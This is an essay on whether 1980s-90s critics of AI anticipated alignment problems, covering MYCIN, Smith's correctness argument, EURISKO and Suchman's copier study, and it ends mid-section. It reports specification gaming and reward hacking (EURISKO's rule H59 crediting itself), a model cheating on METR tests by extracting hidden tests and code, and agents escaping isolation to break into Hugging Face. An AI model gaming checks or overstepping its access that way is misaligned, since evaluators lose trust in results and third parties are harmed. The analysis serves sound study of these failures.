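# Did Sociotechnical Critics of AI in the 1980s and 1990s Anticipate Alignment Problems?

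## The critics, the systems they studied and what counts as anticipation

In the 1980s and 1990s, a scattered group of anthropologists, sociologists and dissenting computer scientists studied artificial intelligence (AI). Some did fieldwork in AI laboratories, some filmed people using the machines, and a few had built AI programs themselves. Their work is called "sociotechnical" because it treats a machine and the people around it as a single system. AI programs then ran mostly on rules and plans that people had written by hand. The critics argued that such instructions are always incomplete, that nobody can write down skilled judgement in full, and that users quietly correct the machine's mistakes.

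A different group of researchers now works on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, or what people value. Some of their concerns resemble the earlier critics' complaints, but people disagree about how much the resemblance matters.

Claims to have worked on alignment first come mainly from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. In *who understands alignment anyway*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2024) describes many of her colleagues in the field as resentful that machine learning researchers are rediscovering their work. One commenter quotes a paper that claims forty years of work on "aligning" technologies to people. Another objects that this work doesn't address what alignment researchers mostly worry about, which is a powerful system that nobody understands, that has its own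 goal and that is clever enough to manipulate people. A better interface, this commenter argues, does nothing about that. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) take a position between these two. They trace their own concerns to the old critiques but also think much technical research has moved past those critiques.

### The systems

An expert system was a program that applied hand-written rules taken from human specialists. The best documented is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains that such a program has two main parts: a knowledge base, which stores facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies them. MYCIN's builders used the term "knowledge engineering" for the work of getting a specialist's knowledge into the knowledge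 base. Usually a physician stated a piece of medical knowledge in English and a programmer turned it into code.

Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a typical rule. If the organism is gram-negative (a result from a laboratory stain), rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is "suggestive evidence" that it is bacteroides. The rule carries a certainty factor of 0.6, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). MYCIN multiplied this factor by the lowest certainty among the three conditions, so if the physician was only 0.8 sure that the organism was anaerobic, and sure of the rest, the conclusion had a certainty of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The program had about 500 such rules and worked backward through them from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It retrieved every rule that bore on that goal and asked the physician for facts the rules could not supply. The physician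 could type WHY to see the rule that had prompted a question.

Planning programs, by contrast, worked out a sequence of actions in advance. The standard early example is Shakey, a robot that researchers at Stanford Research Institute began building in the mid-1960s to move through rooms and shift objects between them. Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, describes how its planner, STRIPS, started from the stated goal, looked for actions that would achieve it, and made the preconditions of those actions into new, smaller goals. To get a box into the next room, the robot had to push it through the doorway, and to push it, the robot first had to be standing next to it. STRIPS kept working backward in this way until it reached the robot's current position. A second program, PLANEX, monitored the progress of the plan rather than the robot itself. Each time a step ran, PLANEX recorded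 the robot as having moved and added a margin of error, and it triggered a camera reading only once the accumulated error had grown large enough.

Many researchers thought this described human action too. Suchman cites the psychologists Miller, Galanter and Pribram, who in 1960 equated an organism's plan with a computer's program. She objected to that equation more than to the robot.

Today's AI systems learn most of their behaviour rather than having it written out by developers. Rudner and Toner (2021) explain in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that developers write an objective function, a formula that scores how well a statistical model is doing, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve the score. Language models are usually trained first to predict the next word of a text, an objective that stands in for the designers' goal of a sensible response to anything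 a user types. Many developers then add human feedback training, in which people compare or rate the model's outputs and their judgements guide further adjustment.

When MYCIN reached a wrong conclusion, someone could find, read and rewrite the rules that produced it. A trained model's wrong answer comes from a large set of numbers that nobody wrote, and the fault may originate in the training objective. An argument about the limits of written rules therefore applies to trained models only through the things people still write or decide by hand: the objective, the test, the instruction to the model and the rating.

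### The critics

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist, arrived at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) as a doctoral student in 1979 and became known for a study of people struggling with a photocopier. Her thesis opens by comparing two navigators. The European charts a course and relates every move to it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off toward an objective and steers by wind, waves and stars, and he could not describe his course if asked. Suchman argues that all human action, planned or unplanned, is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's. She calls this situated action, meaning that people respond to circumstances and use plans as aids rather than as programs that determine what they do.

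Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, studied how scientists pass laboratory skills to one another and applied his findings to expert systems in *Artificial Experts* (1990). Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist, spent years from the mid-1980s in American AI laboratories, watching people build expert systems and asking what they counted as knowledge.

Philip Agre took a doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997) recounts his several years of trying to reform AI by giving it critical methods it lacked, so that people who built systems would also examine the assumptions they built into them. *Making AI Philosophical Again* (Masis, 2025) describes his proposal in grander terms, presenting AI as philosophy in mathematical form, shaped by metaphors inherited through historical accident.

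Two allies worked in other fields. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been attacking AI since a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, arguing that intelligent behaviour rests on common sense and bodily skill that no set of explicit rules captures. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist, argued in 1985 that proving a program correct shows only that it matches a specification, not that the specification fits the world.

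These critics did not reach their views independently. Suchman's thesis thanks Smith for discussions, and Dreyfus sat on her committee. Cambridge University Press listed her book among the companion titles to Agre's *Computation and Human Experience*. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star wrote of an "invisible college" of researchers who shared the ideas that thinking happens in particular settings and that people think in groups, according to a newsletter essay, *The Trojan Door, by Susan Leigh Star*. Agreement between Suchman and Dreyfus is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. The critics also had ties to people who built AI systems. Suchman thanks her colleague Richard Fikes, who designed the photocopier's help system and had earlier co-written STRIPS.

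### Terms from alignment research

A specification is a formal statement of what a system should achieve, such as a rule set, a test or a reward function. In Rudner and Toner's example of how one can go wrong, someone wants a robot to carry a mug across a room in reasonable time without breaking it or anything else. The designer writes a formula that penalises slowness, wrong placement and coming too close to other objects. The system is aligned in this example if the robot's behaviour matches what the person wanted, and most problems start with the formula meant to express that.

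Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a specification while defeating its purpose. When the specification is a reward, researchers call it reward hacking. It can happen without a machine, as in a story Rudner and Toner retell about a captive dolphin in Mississippi. Its handlers gave it fish for bringing them litter, so the dolphin stowed litter in a corner of its pool and tore off small pieces, trading each one for a fish.

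"Fragile values" is shorthand for the claim that strong optimisation can produce a very bad outcome if its goal leaves out even one thing people care about. Suppose a family asks an estate agent for the cheapest house with four bedrooms and a garden, but forgets to mention damp. An agent who makes a few calls will probably find an ordinary house, but one who searches every house in the country for the lowest price will not, because damp makes houses cheaper. The harder the agent searches, the more likely the house is to have a problem the family forgot to mention.

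Human oversight means people checking, correcting or stopping an AI system. It is shallow when they approve what they cannot judge, as when a parent who never learned calculus approves a child's calculus homework.

### What counts as anticipation

Old texts that resemble new worries are easy to find, so a claim of anticipation should be split into three questions: whether the old text describes the failure, whether it gives the cause that researchers now accept, and whether it describes what happens as systems grow more capable. A text can do well on one question and badly on the others, so an average of the three would not be very informative.

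Describing a failure is not enough to count as anticipating it. Rudner and Toner relay one computer scientist's comparison of specification problems to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for. If description were enough, Ovid would count as having anticipated these problems before anyone else, because he told that story.

Identifying the cause is a harder test. On Rudner and Toner's account, systems go wrong because training forces designers to write down a simplified proxy for what they want, and good proxies are harder to find for more complex tasks. A critic who blamed the same accident on careless programmers, or on the machine's lack of a body, would have foreseen the accident but recommended the wrong repair. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) illustrates the difference between describing behaviour and explaining it. It examines AI agents that write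 down a plan, act, and then report on what they did. The agents dropped about a quarter of their stated steps, and people were no more likely to intervene afterwards when they had. The paper calls this consistent with Suchman's view "at the descriptive level". The agents' reports also tended to present the departures as part of the plan. The paper leaves open whether this comes from training toward coherent stories, a way of summarising that relies on the plan, or something else.

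Capability matters because some failures should shrink as systems improve, while others should grow. A help system that mistakes what its user is doing might just need to be better. But a bad objective should cause more trouble in a stronger optimiser, which finds more ways around it and is given more to do. Rudner and Toner expect specification problems to do limited harm in simple, narrow applications and to "begin to bite" as systems become more advanced. A critic who thought the machines would stay clumsy had no reason to distinguish between the two kinds of failure.

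Anticipation also differs from influence. A writer can foresee a problem that later researchers rediscover without having read the work, and a text can change a field even if its predictions about the field are wrong. Some of the critics had well-documented influence. Clancey (1993), in *Guidon-Manage Revisited*, recalls that researchers on tutoring programs agreed almost universally about the nature of knowledge until the late 1980s, when theories of situated cognition threw them into "considerable confusion". Looking back after two decades, Suchman notes in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* that computing researchers read her book far more than anthropologists did, and maintains that its argument "holds equally well today". None of this establishes that she foresaw misalignment, but it does mean that some later descriptions of problems may resemble hers because designers had read her and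 naturally used her terms.

Hindsight makes it easy to read later concerns into old texts, especially where the wording is vague. When Suchman calls plans "inherently vague", the remark is closer to praise in context, because vagueness lets people state an intention without spelling out the course their action will take. A reader with specification gaming in mind can easily mistake it for a warning about incomplete objectives. But an objective function has nearly the opposite defect, because it is exact about something slightly different from what the designer wanted. Present concerns can also distort how people read a whole programme. Blackwell (2025), in *Two cultures of interdisciplinarity*, connects the way people now take Agre's proposal with widespread anxiety about the ethics of AI, whereas Agre's own account focuses on a field that he thought was intellectually stuck.

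Selective quotation is another problem. The critics wrote a great deal, and later readers choose which passages to quote. The encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* quotes the historian Daniel Crevier's judgment that time had proven the accuracy of "some of Dreyfus's comments", but that phrase doesn't indicate what share of the comments were accurate.

Accounts of the critics' foresight tend to leave out their failed predictions. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books summarised Dreyfus as claiming that AI's failures were inevitable, and that its trivial early successes would run out once researchers tried something more complex, because more of the same would not solve the problem. That claim held up rather well for AI built on hand-written symbols. It is hard to reconcile with language models, which improved in large part because developers trained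 bigger ones on more text. Anyone who credits Dreyfus with foresight also has to take this into account, along with the other critics' doubts about what machines could do.

The critics and at least some of the people they criticised agreed that specialists cannot simply recite their expertise. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that it was "totally useless" for MYCIN's builders to ask their medical experts to tell them everything they knew, and that talking through specific difficult patients worked better. Critics therefore deserve credit for foresight only for what they added to this shared understanding.

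## Incomplete instructions and specification gaming

Most instructions leave a great deal out, and people rarely notice because whoever carries them out fills in the rest. The critics based an argument about machines on this fact. The argument began in sociology, and by 1985 a computer scientist had turned it into a claim about software that nearly describes specification gaming.

### Why instructions stay incomplete

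The sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied how people make sense of one another in everyday life. Suchman retells an exercise he set his students. They had to write a simple conversation on the left side of a page and, on the right, what the speakers had understood each other to be talking about. Many asked how much he wanted them to write. The work grew as he demanded more accuracy and clarity. Finally, he told them to assume he would know only what he could read literally on the page, and they gave up, complaining that the task was impossible.

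Suchman thinks that even a more patient student could not have finished, because each explanation the students wrote also needed explaining and so added to what they were supposed to describe.

The exercise involved describing a conversation, but an instruction is also a description. It describes what somebody wants done, and its reader has to bring the same sort of unstated understanding to it.

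AI researchers knew that their programs lacked this background, and some of them tried to write it down. Schank and Abelson sorted everyday life into "scripts" for situations such as restaurants, birthday parties and football games, each with a normal sequence of events and typical mishaps. The philosopher Margaret Boden listed what a person must know to buy bread, including which bakers are open that day, how to get to the shop, how customers talk to shopkeepers and how to count out the coins. Suchman complains that such lists are always partial, though their writers imply that they could finish them given time and space. Her concern is how to decide what belongs on a list, not its length, since researchers would eventually finish a list that was merely long. They had found no rules for deciding this that didn't rest on some further unwritten judgement.

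She also borrows an example from Dreyfus, in which a man dashes out of his office. If someone asks him whether he believed that the floor continued on the other side of the door, he will say yes, but he hadn't been thinking about the floor at all. Suchman concludes that people produce background assumptions like this one when somebody questions what they did, and that there is no particular reason to think the assumption was in their heads beforehand. Someone writing a specification therefore can't always find the missing clause by thinking harder about what they want, and may only be able to state it after something has gone wrong.

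Her view of plans fits with this. People use plans as resources, consulting them when they decide what to do and again when they explain what they did. During an activity, they mostly formulate rules and procedures only when something breaks or an unfamiliar tool gets in the way. Even then, the rules depend on skills that nobody has written down. A planning program has only the plan, so its builders have to fill in everything a person would have worked out on the spot, which is the same problem Garfinkel's exercise posed.

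James Allen, an AI researcher whom Suchman discusses, had also noticed that no list of movements defines an action such as turning on a light. It usually means flipping a switch, but in a basement it may mean tightening the bulb, and in an old house it may mean hitting the wall. Allen therefore defined the action by its effect, as doing something that makes a light come on when it was off. This definition covers methods that nobody has thought of yet, which is useful for recognising what people are doing. It also shows how gaming becomes possible, because it accepts any method that produces the effect, including ones that the person who asked for light would hate.

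### What a proof of correctness proves

Brian Cantwell Smith worked in the same laboratory at Xerox PARC as Suchman. He wrote *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, part of a physicians' congress in Budapest. The US Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on program verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a program is correct. Smith argued that if computers controlled missile launches, proving all their programs correct should not reassure people.

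He begins with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe it, because international tension was not particularly high, the system was new, and Khrushchev was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen.

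Nobody had proved the Thule software correct, but Smith argues that a proof would probably not have exposed the problem. Designers start from a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world they care about, and the model at Thule left out the moon. They then write the specification, and a program meant to satisfy it, in terms of that model. For a milk round, the specification might be one delivery to each store by the shortest total route, while the program would be a list of directions for the driver, such as go four blocks north, turn right and stop at the grocer's. A proof of correctness shows that anything that obeys the program will satisfy the specification, but not that the model behind both fits the world. Smith thought computer scientists should call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

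His worked example is a program that factors numbers. The programmer specifies that, given a number C, the program must produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The program tries pairs of numbers until it finds one that works, and the programmer proves that it meets the specification. Then the programmer tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The program will always return 1 and C. The proof is sound, but the programmer forgot to specify that the factors must be other than 1 and C.

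So the programmer changes the specification to require that A ≠ 1, B ≠ 1 and A × B = C, and changes the program to match. Smith points out that the new program might return −1 and −14. These numbers meet the new specification, since neither is 1 and their product is 14, but they still aren't what the programmer intended.

In this case the patching can end. If the programmer asks for whole numbers greater than 1, only 2 and 7 are left. Smith accepts that many such bugs come from sloppiness about the model, and that trying to write a proof often exposes them. He also notes that mathematics is a special case, because its subject matter already consists of abstract structures. The factoring example therefore shows that a program can be proved to meet its specification and still defeat its purpose, but not that every specification must be incomplete.

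He asks the reader to imagine ordering a refrigerator from an outside supplier, under a contract meant to be precise enough that anything meeting it would satisfy the buyer. The refrigerator must keep its contents between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, use at most 200 watts, cost less than $100 to make and hold half a cubic metre. These terms would allow a cold plastic bag, a refrigerator that weighs more than a ton, or one that fires projectiles when someone opens the door.

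The contract can also fail by rejecting good refrigerators. A customer might put a running toaster inside or unplug the refrigerator, then complain about the temperature. To prevent that, the contract would also have to specify proper use, which means describing part of the kitchen. Smith concludes that no specification can include everything its writer wants. People can use short contracts because they interpret them with common sense, which the programs of 1985 did not have.

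Following the computer scientist Terry Winograd, he allows that some subjects, such as blood infections, warehouse stocks and flight paths, are fairly systematic, at least compared with negotiation or teaching. This makes his claim more moderate than Garfinkel's exercise might suggest, and probably more accurate. A specification can be good enough for a narrow job, but the risk grows as the job involves more of ordinary life.

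Smith also asks whose intention a correct program is supposed to match. He imagines a chain in which the people want peace, the President thinks this requires a strong defence, and the Defense Department thinks a strong defence requires nuclear weapons. The weapons designers ask for systems to monitor radar, the computer companies are asked to respond to six radar patterns, and finally a technician writes a program that reacts to the difference between two volts and four. The program may do exactly what the technician meant and still fail everybody further up the chain, or fail to do what people would say, twenty years later, that someone should have intended. Smith leaves the question open. Definitions of alignment contain the same ambiguity when they group together designers, users and what people value.

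### How a search finds the gap

Specification gaming requires a gap between what someone wants and what they have specified, and a process that finds it. In the factoring example, the true goal is a pair of factors that a schoolteacher would accept, and the proxy is whether the product equals 14.

Eight ordered pairs of integers satisfy the first specification: (1, 14), (2, 7), (−1, −14), (−2, −7), and the reverse of each. The programmer wants only two of them. The patch removes (1, 14) and (14, 1), leaving six pairs, including the two the programmer wants. Which pair the program returns depends on how it searches, and Smith says only that it tries pairs successively. The table shows some possibilities.

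| How the program chooses A | First specification | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Tries 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on; stops at the first success | 1 and 14 | −1 and −14 |
| Tries 1, 2, 3 and so on; stops at the first success | 1 and 14 | 2 and 7 |
| Tries 2, 3, 4 and so on; stops at the first success | 2 and 7 | 2 and 7 |
| Checks every positive whole number; keeps the lowest sum | 2 and 7 | 2 and 7 |
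| Checks every whole number, negative ones included; keeps the lowest sum | −1 and −14 | −1 and −14 |

The first row reproduces Smith's story. A programmer who happened to start the search at 2 would get the right answer for 14 and might conclude that the original specification was fine. The specification would still have the same gap, but this search would reach a good answer before a bad one.

The last two rows add a preference. Suppose the programmer wants the two factors to be close together and asks for the pair with the lowest sum. This works well over positive numbers, since 2 + 7 = 9 and 1 + 14 = 15, and it also hides the flaw in the first specification. If the program may also consider negative numbers, it finds that −1 + −14 = −15, which is lower than any other sum. The goal and the formula haven't changed, but the program has more candidates to compare, and the formula now picks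 the wrong pair regardless of the order in which the program searches. The estate agent who searched the whole country for the cheapest house and found a damp one went wrong in the same way.

The number 13 causes a different problem. Because it is prime, no pair exists that the programmer would accept, but two pairs still pass the patched specification, −1 and −13 in either order. A program that must return a passing pair therefore has to return one the programmer would reject.

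### EURISKO

Before Smith wrote his essay, a program had shown on a much larger scale what a search can do with incomplete rules. *EURISKO* (1983) describes Lenat's attempt at Stanford to build a program that learned by discovery. The program stored concepts and rules of thumb as records, and gave each record a score from 0 to 1,000 for how useful it had been. It altered the records, tried out the results and adjusted the scores.

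Lenat entered EURISKO in the 1981 national tournament of a war game called Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten possible values each, and a fleet could contain up to 100 different ships, so there were far too many combinations for anyone to check them all. EURISKO designed fleets, simulated battles between them, turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules, and used those rules to design the next fleets. The process took some 1,300 hours of computing. Lenat looked over the results every morning, threw out rules he thought were bad and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40 per cent, and said that neither could have won alone.

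The game's designers had done their own computer analysis, which recommended about twenty enormous ships. Most entrants brought something similar. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with large numbers of small missiles. In a typical first exchange it lost about 15 ships and sank 5, which left 81 against 15, and it soon defeated the rest.

Some of the fleet's advantages had little to do with fighting. It included one tiny, agile ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. If the battle went badly, the rules allowed Lenat to leave that ship in front, withdraw all the others for repairs and then in effect start again. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew also reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

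EURISKO's fleet won. The organisers then changed the rules to remove its unusual advantages, partly by banning repairs, but in 1982 EURISKO won again with a fleet made up mostly of fast ships with no armour. The organisers, with a hundred pages of rules, had much the same experience as Smith's programmer, who patches a specification and gets −1 and −14.

Lenat called EURISKO's discoveries loopholes and said that most of them concerned the fine structure of the rules and had little to do with real naval design. He explained that any model of the real world that fits into a hundred pages is bound to be incomplete, and he expected this to help the program. Human players mostly designed fleets by analogy with real life, so they kept to sensible-looking ones. EURISKO had few preconceptions, "thanks to its absence of common sense knowledge". Smith also noticed that programs lacked common sense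 and concluded that nothing would fill the gaps in a specification, but Lenat saw that this lack could also lead a program to try designs that people skipped.

The same kind of search could produce things people wanted. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons applied EURISKO to three-dimensional electronic devices and reported some novel designs in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*. EURISKO had no separate loophole-finding component that Lenat could have removed.

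Whether the fleets count as specification gaming depends on Smith's question about whose intention matters. The organisers were "chagrined" that such a bizarre fleet had won, but Lenat had set out to win the tournament, and he did. A clearer case is H59, a rule that EURISKO had written, which quickly reached 999 on a score meant to measure usefulness. Lenat and his colleagues were excited and then puzzled, because they couldn't see what made it so good. After close monitoring, they found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a promising new conjecture appeared, so its score rose for discoveries that other rules had made.

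EURISKO produced many rules and valued the ones with high scores, so a rule that raised its own score did well without any plan or wish to deceive. Lenat found this hard to prevent because the rules could modify all of the program's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally set aside a small section of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Alignment researchers would call the problem reward hacking, and they would recognise the remedy too.

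The critics could easily have heard about this. Lenat thanks Xerox PARC for the use of its computers and John Seely Brown for comments on the paper. Brown managed the laboratory where Suchman and Smith worked, and he later wrote *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* with Lenat. Yet Smith's essay doesn't mention EURISKO, even though H59 would have suited his argument better than the factoring program does. Suchman takes the examples in her account of planning from systems such as Shakey. It is unclear whether any of the other critics discussed H59 or the tournament. The critics may have known about EURISKO and thought it irrelevant to their criticism, because they were disputing claims that programs reproduced human reasoning, and EURISKO's fleets looked nothing like the product of human reasoning.

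### Evidence from 2026

Current models game specifications often enough to interfere with attempts to measure their abilities. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks, the longest of which would take a person a whole day.

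METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as its authors expected. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted attempts that involved cheating as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, well beyond the range that its tasks can measure reliably. When it discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, but it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

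The model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations, and only the definition of completing a task changed. Smith's programmer could see that 1 and 14 was the wrong answer, but METR had to decide which of a large number of attempts the task writers would have accepted. Its estimate of the model's ability depended on those decisions.

The detected cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was higher than for any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic software for running models as agents. METR judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, so its unusually high rate does not reflect unusual ability or prove that more capable models cheat more. METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect the rate. This supports the critics because it suggests that some of the cheating depends on how the instructions were written. OpenAI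 had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents went much further. During a test of their ability to exploit software vulnerabilities, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had been communicating. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that decided whether they had passed.

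Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Like the program asked to factor 13 under the patched specification, they could pass only in a way the designers would reject. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, so they put some of their effort into getting around a safeguard that did not exist.

### Where the match breaks down

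Smith described specification gaming, and few current explanations are clearer. His factoring program satisfies every word of its specification but is useless to the person who wrote it, and his patch shows why fixing one loophole may just lead to another. Suchman and Garfinkel didn't describe this failure, because neither of their cases involved a system that did well on a measure by defeating its purpose. Garfinkel's students could not finish a description, and Suchman's photocopier users were dealing with a machine that misread what they were doing.

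The critics deserve about half the credit for explaining the cause of specification gaming. They explained why designers can't close every gap in advance. Smith's account, in which every model has to leave things out, is close to Rudner and Toner's explanation of why designers end up with simplified proxies. But gaps alone don't explain gaming, since people's instructions to one another also have gaps and mostly work. A system that games its specification settles on a gap because the gap scores well. At Thule, nothing was searching for the gap in the system's model of the world. The moon rose, and a cleverer program working from the same model would have made the same mistake. Smith included a search in his own example but didn't ask why it arrived at 1 and 14 when 2 and 7 was also available.

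Smith's essay didn't take the missing step, though it is arguably a small one. Someone who knows that every specification has holes, and that computers can try a vast number of possibilities, should be able to work out the rest. Lenat had published the essential point two years earlier. If anyone in the early 1980s explained how incomplete rules and a powerful search combine, it was Lenat, who built AI programs and was pleased with the result.

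Another weakness in the critics' explanation is their assumption that a machine goes wrong because it lacks the common sense to know what its instructions leave out. This doesn't fit the Hugging Face incident very well, because METR reports that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR's evidence is the agents' written reasoning, which may be an imperfect guide to what produced their behaviour. Still, more background knowledge would not obviously have stopped them. The definition of cheating that METR used for GPT-5.6 Sol also includes strategies that the task had disallowed. In those cases the instructions covered the situation but the scoring did not. Smith's chain from the President to the technician allows for this, because a gap can open at any link, including the one between what people tell a system to do and what they reward it for.

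The critics did not anticipate that specification gaming could get worse as systems become more capable. Smith thought the limits he described were permanent. Even if someone built a truly responsible computer in another thousand years, he wrote, it would sometimes do the wrong thing, because any model must leave something out. His argument implies that better systems will still make mistakes, but not that a better search will find more loopholes or that anyone should worry more about a specification as the system working on it improves.

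Lenat didn't say so either. He said EURISKO might have "arrived" when it first failed to win the tournament. He was probably joking, but the joke makes sense only if a program with more common sense would stop finding strange fleets and design ordinary ones. GPT-5.6 Sol has far more common sense than EURISKO had, and it still looked for the hidden tests. The consequences have also grown as systems have become more capable, from H59 adding its name to a list inside Lenat's program to the agents in July being able to break into another company.

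## Inferring what a person wants from what they do

If people cannot write down everything they want, a system might still work it out by watching them. AI researchers have been developing methods for this since at least 2000, and some alignment researchers see them as an alternative to writing objectives by hand. The photocopier help system in Suchman's thesis relied on a cruder version of the same idea. It inferred what people were doing from a few traces of their behaviour, and she recorded its mistakes in detail.

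### The help system

Xerox advertised the copier with a figure in a white lab coat and promised that users only had to press the green button. Suchman recalls in the second edition of her book that customers complained it was "too complicated". She spent about twenty hours watching new users in offices and found their troubles as confusing as they did, which convinced her she needed videotape. Meanwhile, her colleagues at PARC built a program to coach people through using the copier.

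The program first prompted the user to describe their originals and the copies they wanted. It turned the answers into a job specification, used that to select a plan, and showed the plan on a screen one instruction at a time. It detected only selections on the screen and certain physical changes to the copier, such as a cover closing. The designers assumed that a user who produced the right changes in the right order was following the plan.

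To make two-sided copies of a book, a user first had to copy each page on the glass, because the automatic feeder took only loose sheets. The program divided this first stage into six steps:

1. Set the control panel.
2. Tell the user to raise the feeder.
3. Tell the user to put the page on the glass and close the document cover.
4. Get the copier ready.
5. Tell the user to press Start.
6. Finish printing.

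The program checked these steps from the last to the first. Step 6 required the copier to be printing. If it was not, the program went back to step 5, which required the panel to be set, the feeder raised, the cover closed and the copier ready. If one of these conditions was not met, the program went to the step that would meet it and displayed that step's instruction.

This worked well for two users who found that their original was too large and started over to make a reduced copy. The feeder was already up and the cover closed, so the program skipped the instructions for those steps and displayed the one to press Start. One of the users had predicted this, remembering the Start button from the first attempt. The program seemed to be keeping track of their actions, but it had no record of them and could not detect whether there was anything on the glass.

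The same method later failed. They had copied the whole book onto loose sheets, but the two-sided copies came out with the pages in the wrong order. They tried again without changing the job specification, because they still wanted two-sided copies of a book. The program displayed instructions to prepare the book for copying, and they waited for it to detect that they had already done so. One of them opened and shut a section of the copier, hoping that "it'll think we're done". Suchman notes that this would have worked if they had used the right cover. Eventually they thought of going back to the question about whether the document was bound and answering no.

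The users had correctly told the program their overall goal, but at that moment they were doing a smaller task within it, and the program incorrectly inferred what they wanted next.

### Two readings of the same actions

Suchman filmed people who had never used the help system, because experienced users no longer show how much work it takes to make sense of a machine. She encouraged the newcomers to come in pairs, because two people sharing a job that one could do alone have to tell each other what they think is going on. This gave her a running commentary without her having to ask for it.

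She transcribed the tapes in four columns. The two outer columns showed how the user and the designers understood what was happening, and the two inner columns showed everything that passed between user and machine. The table condenses her transcript of two people who wanted four copies of a three-page document with loose pages.

| User actions the machine could not detect | User actions it could detect | Effects the user saw | The design's rationale |
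|---|---|---|---|
| They plan to copy one page at a time | A page goes into the feeder | An instruction to press Start | The originals are in place |
| One asks whether it made four of the first page | Someone selects Start | Four copies, and a message that the copies are done | The job is complete, so the user should remove the originals |
| She takes out page one to make room for page two | The feeder is empty | An instruction to remove the copies | The user should clear the output tray |
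| She puts in page two and looks for an instruction to do so | The feeder contains a page | An instruction to remove the original | The feeder must be empty before the job can end |

The instructions said to load all the pages at once, but Suchman found no sign that these users had read them. Earlier copiers took one page at a time, so the users probably thought they knew what to do. Anyone familiar with this copier would have understood the mistake as soon as the user asked whether it had made four copies of the first page. The user looked at the screen for an answer, but the message there was true under either interpretation.

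When the program instructed her to remove the original, she thought this meant making room for the next page, which she had just done. She was now waiting for the copier to print page two, but the program would not continue until the feeder was empty. Suchman calls this a garden path, a misunderstanding that nobody notices when it happens and that is hard to trace afterwards.

The mistake went unnoticed partly because the program responded to a single page in the feeder exactly as it would have to three. The users also took each new display as approval, because in conversation moving on to the next point usually means that the last one went well. Another pair shut a whole section of the copier when they should have slid a small cover inside it. This put the copier back in an earlier state, so the program repeated an earlier instruction, which the pair took for the next one. One said they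 must have done the last step correctly. The other pointed out that they had only banged the section down and hadn't slid anything to the left, but they carried on.

A designer could have made the program reject a single page. Suchman considers this check and replies that it is only a substitute for hearing what users say about their intentions. It would also annoy anyone who wanted to copy just one page.

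### Goals and mistakes

Reward learning is the modern attempt to infer goals from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward function, a formula that scores its actions, and learns to choose actions that score well. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that would explain somebody's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed assistance games in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In these games, a person and a machine both try to score well on the same reward function, but only the person knows it at the start, so the machine has a reason to find out more before it acts.

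Both approaches must assume something about how people's wants lead to their actions. A common assumption is that people are "noisily rational", meaning they choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they usually pick the better option and their mistakes are random.

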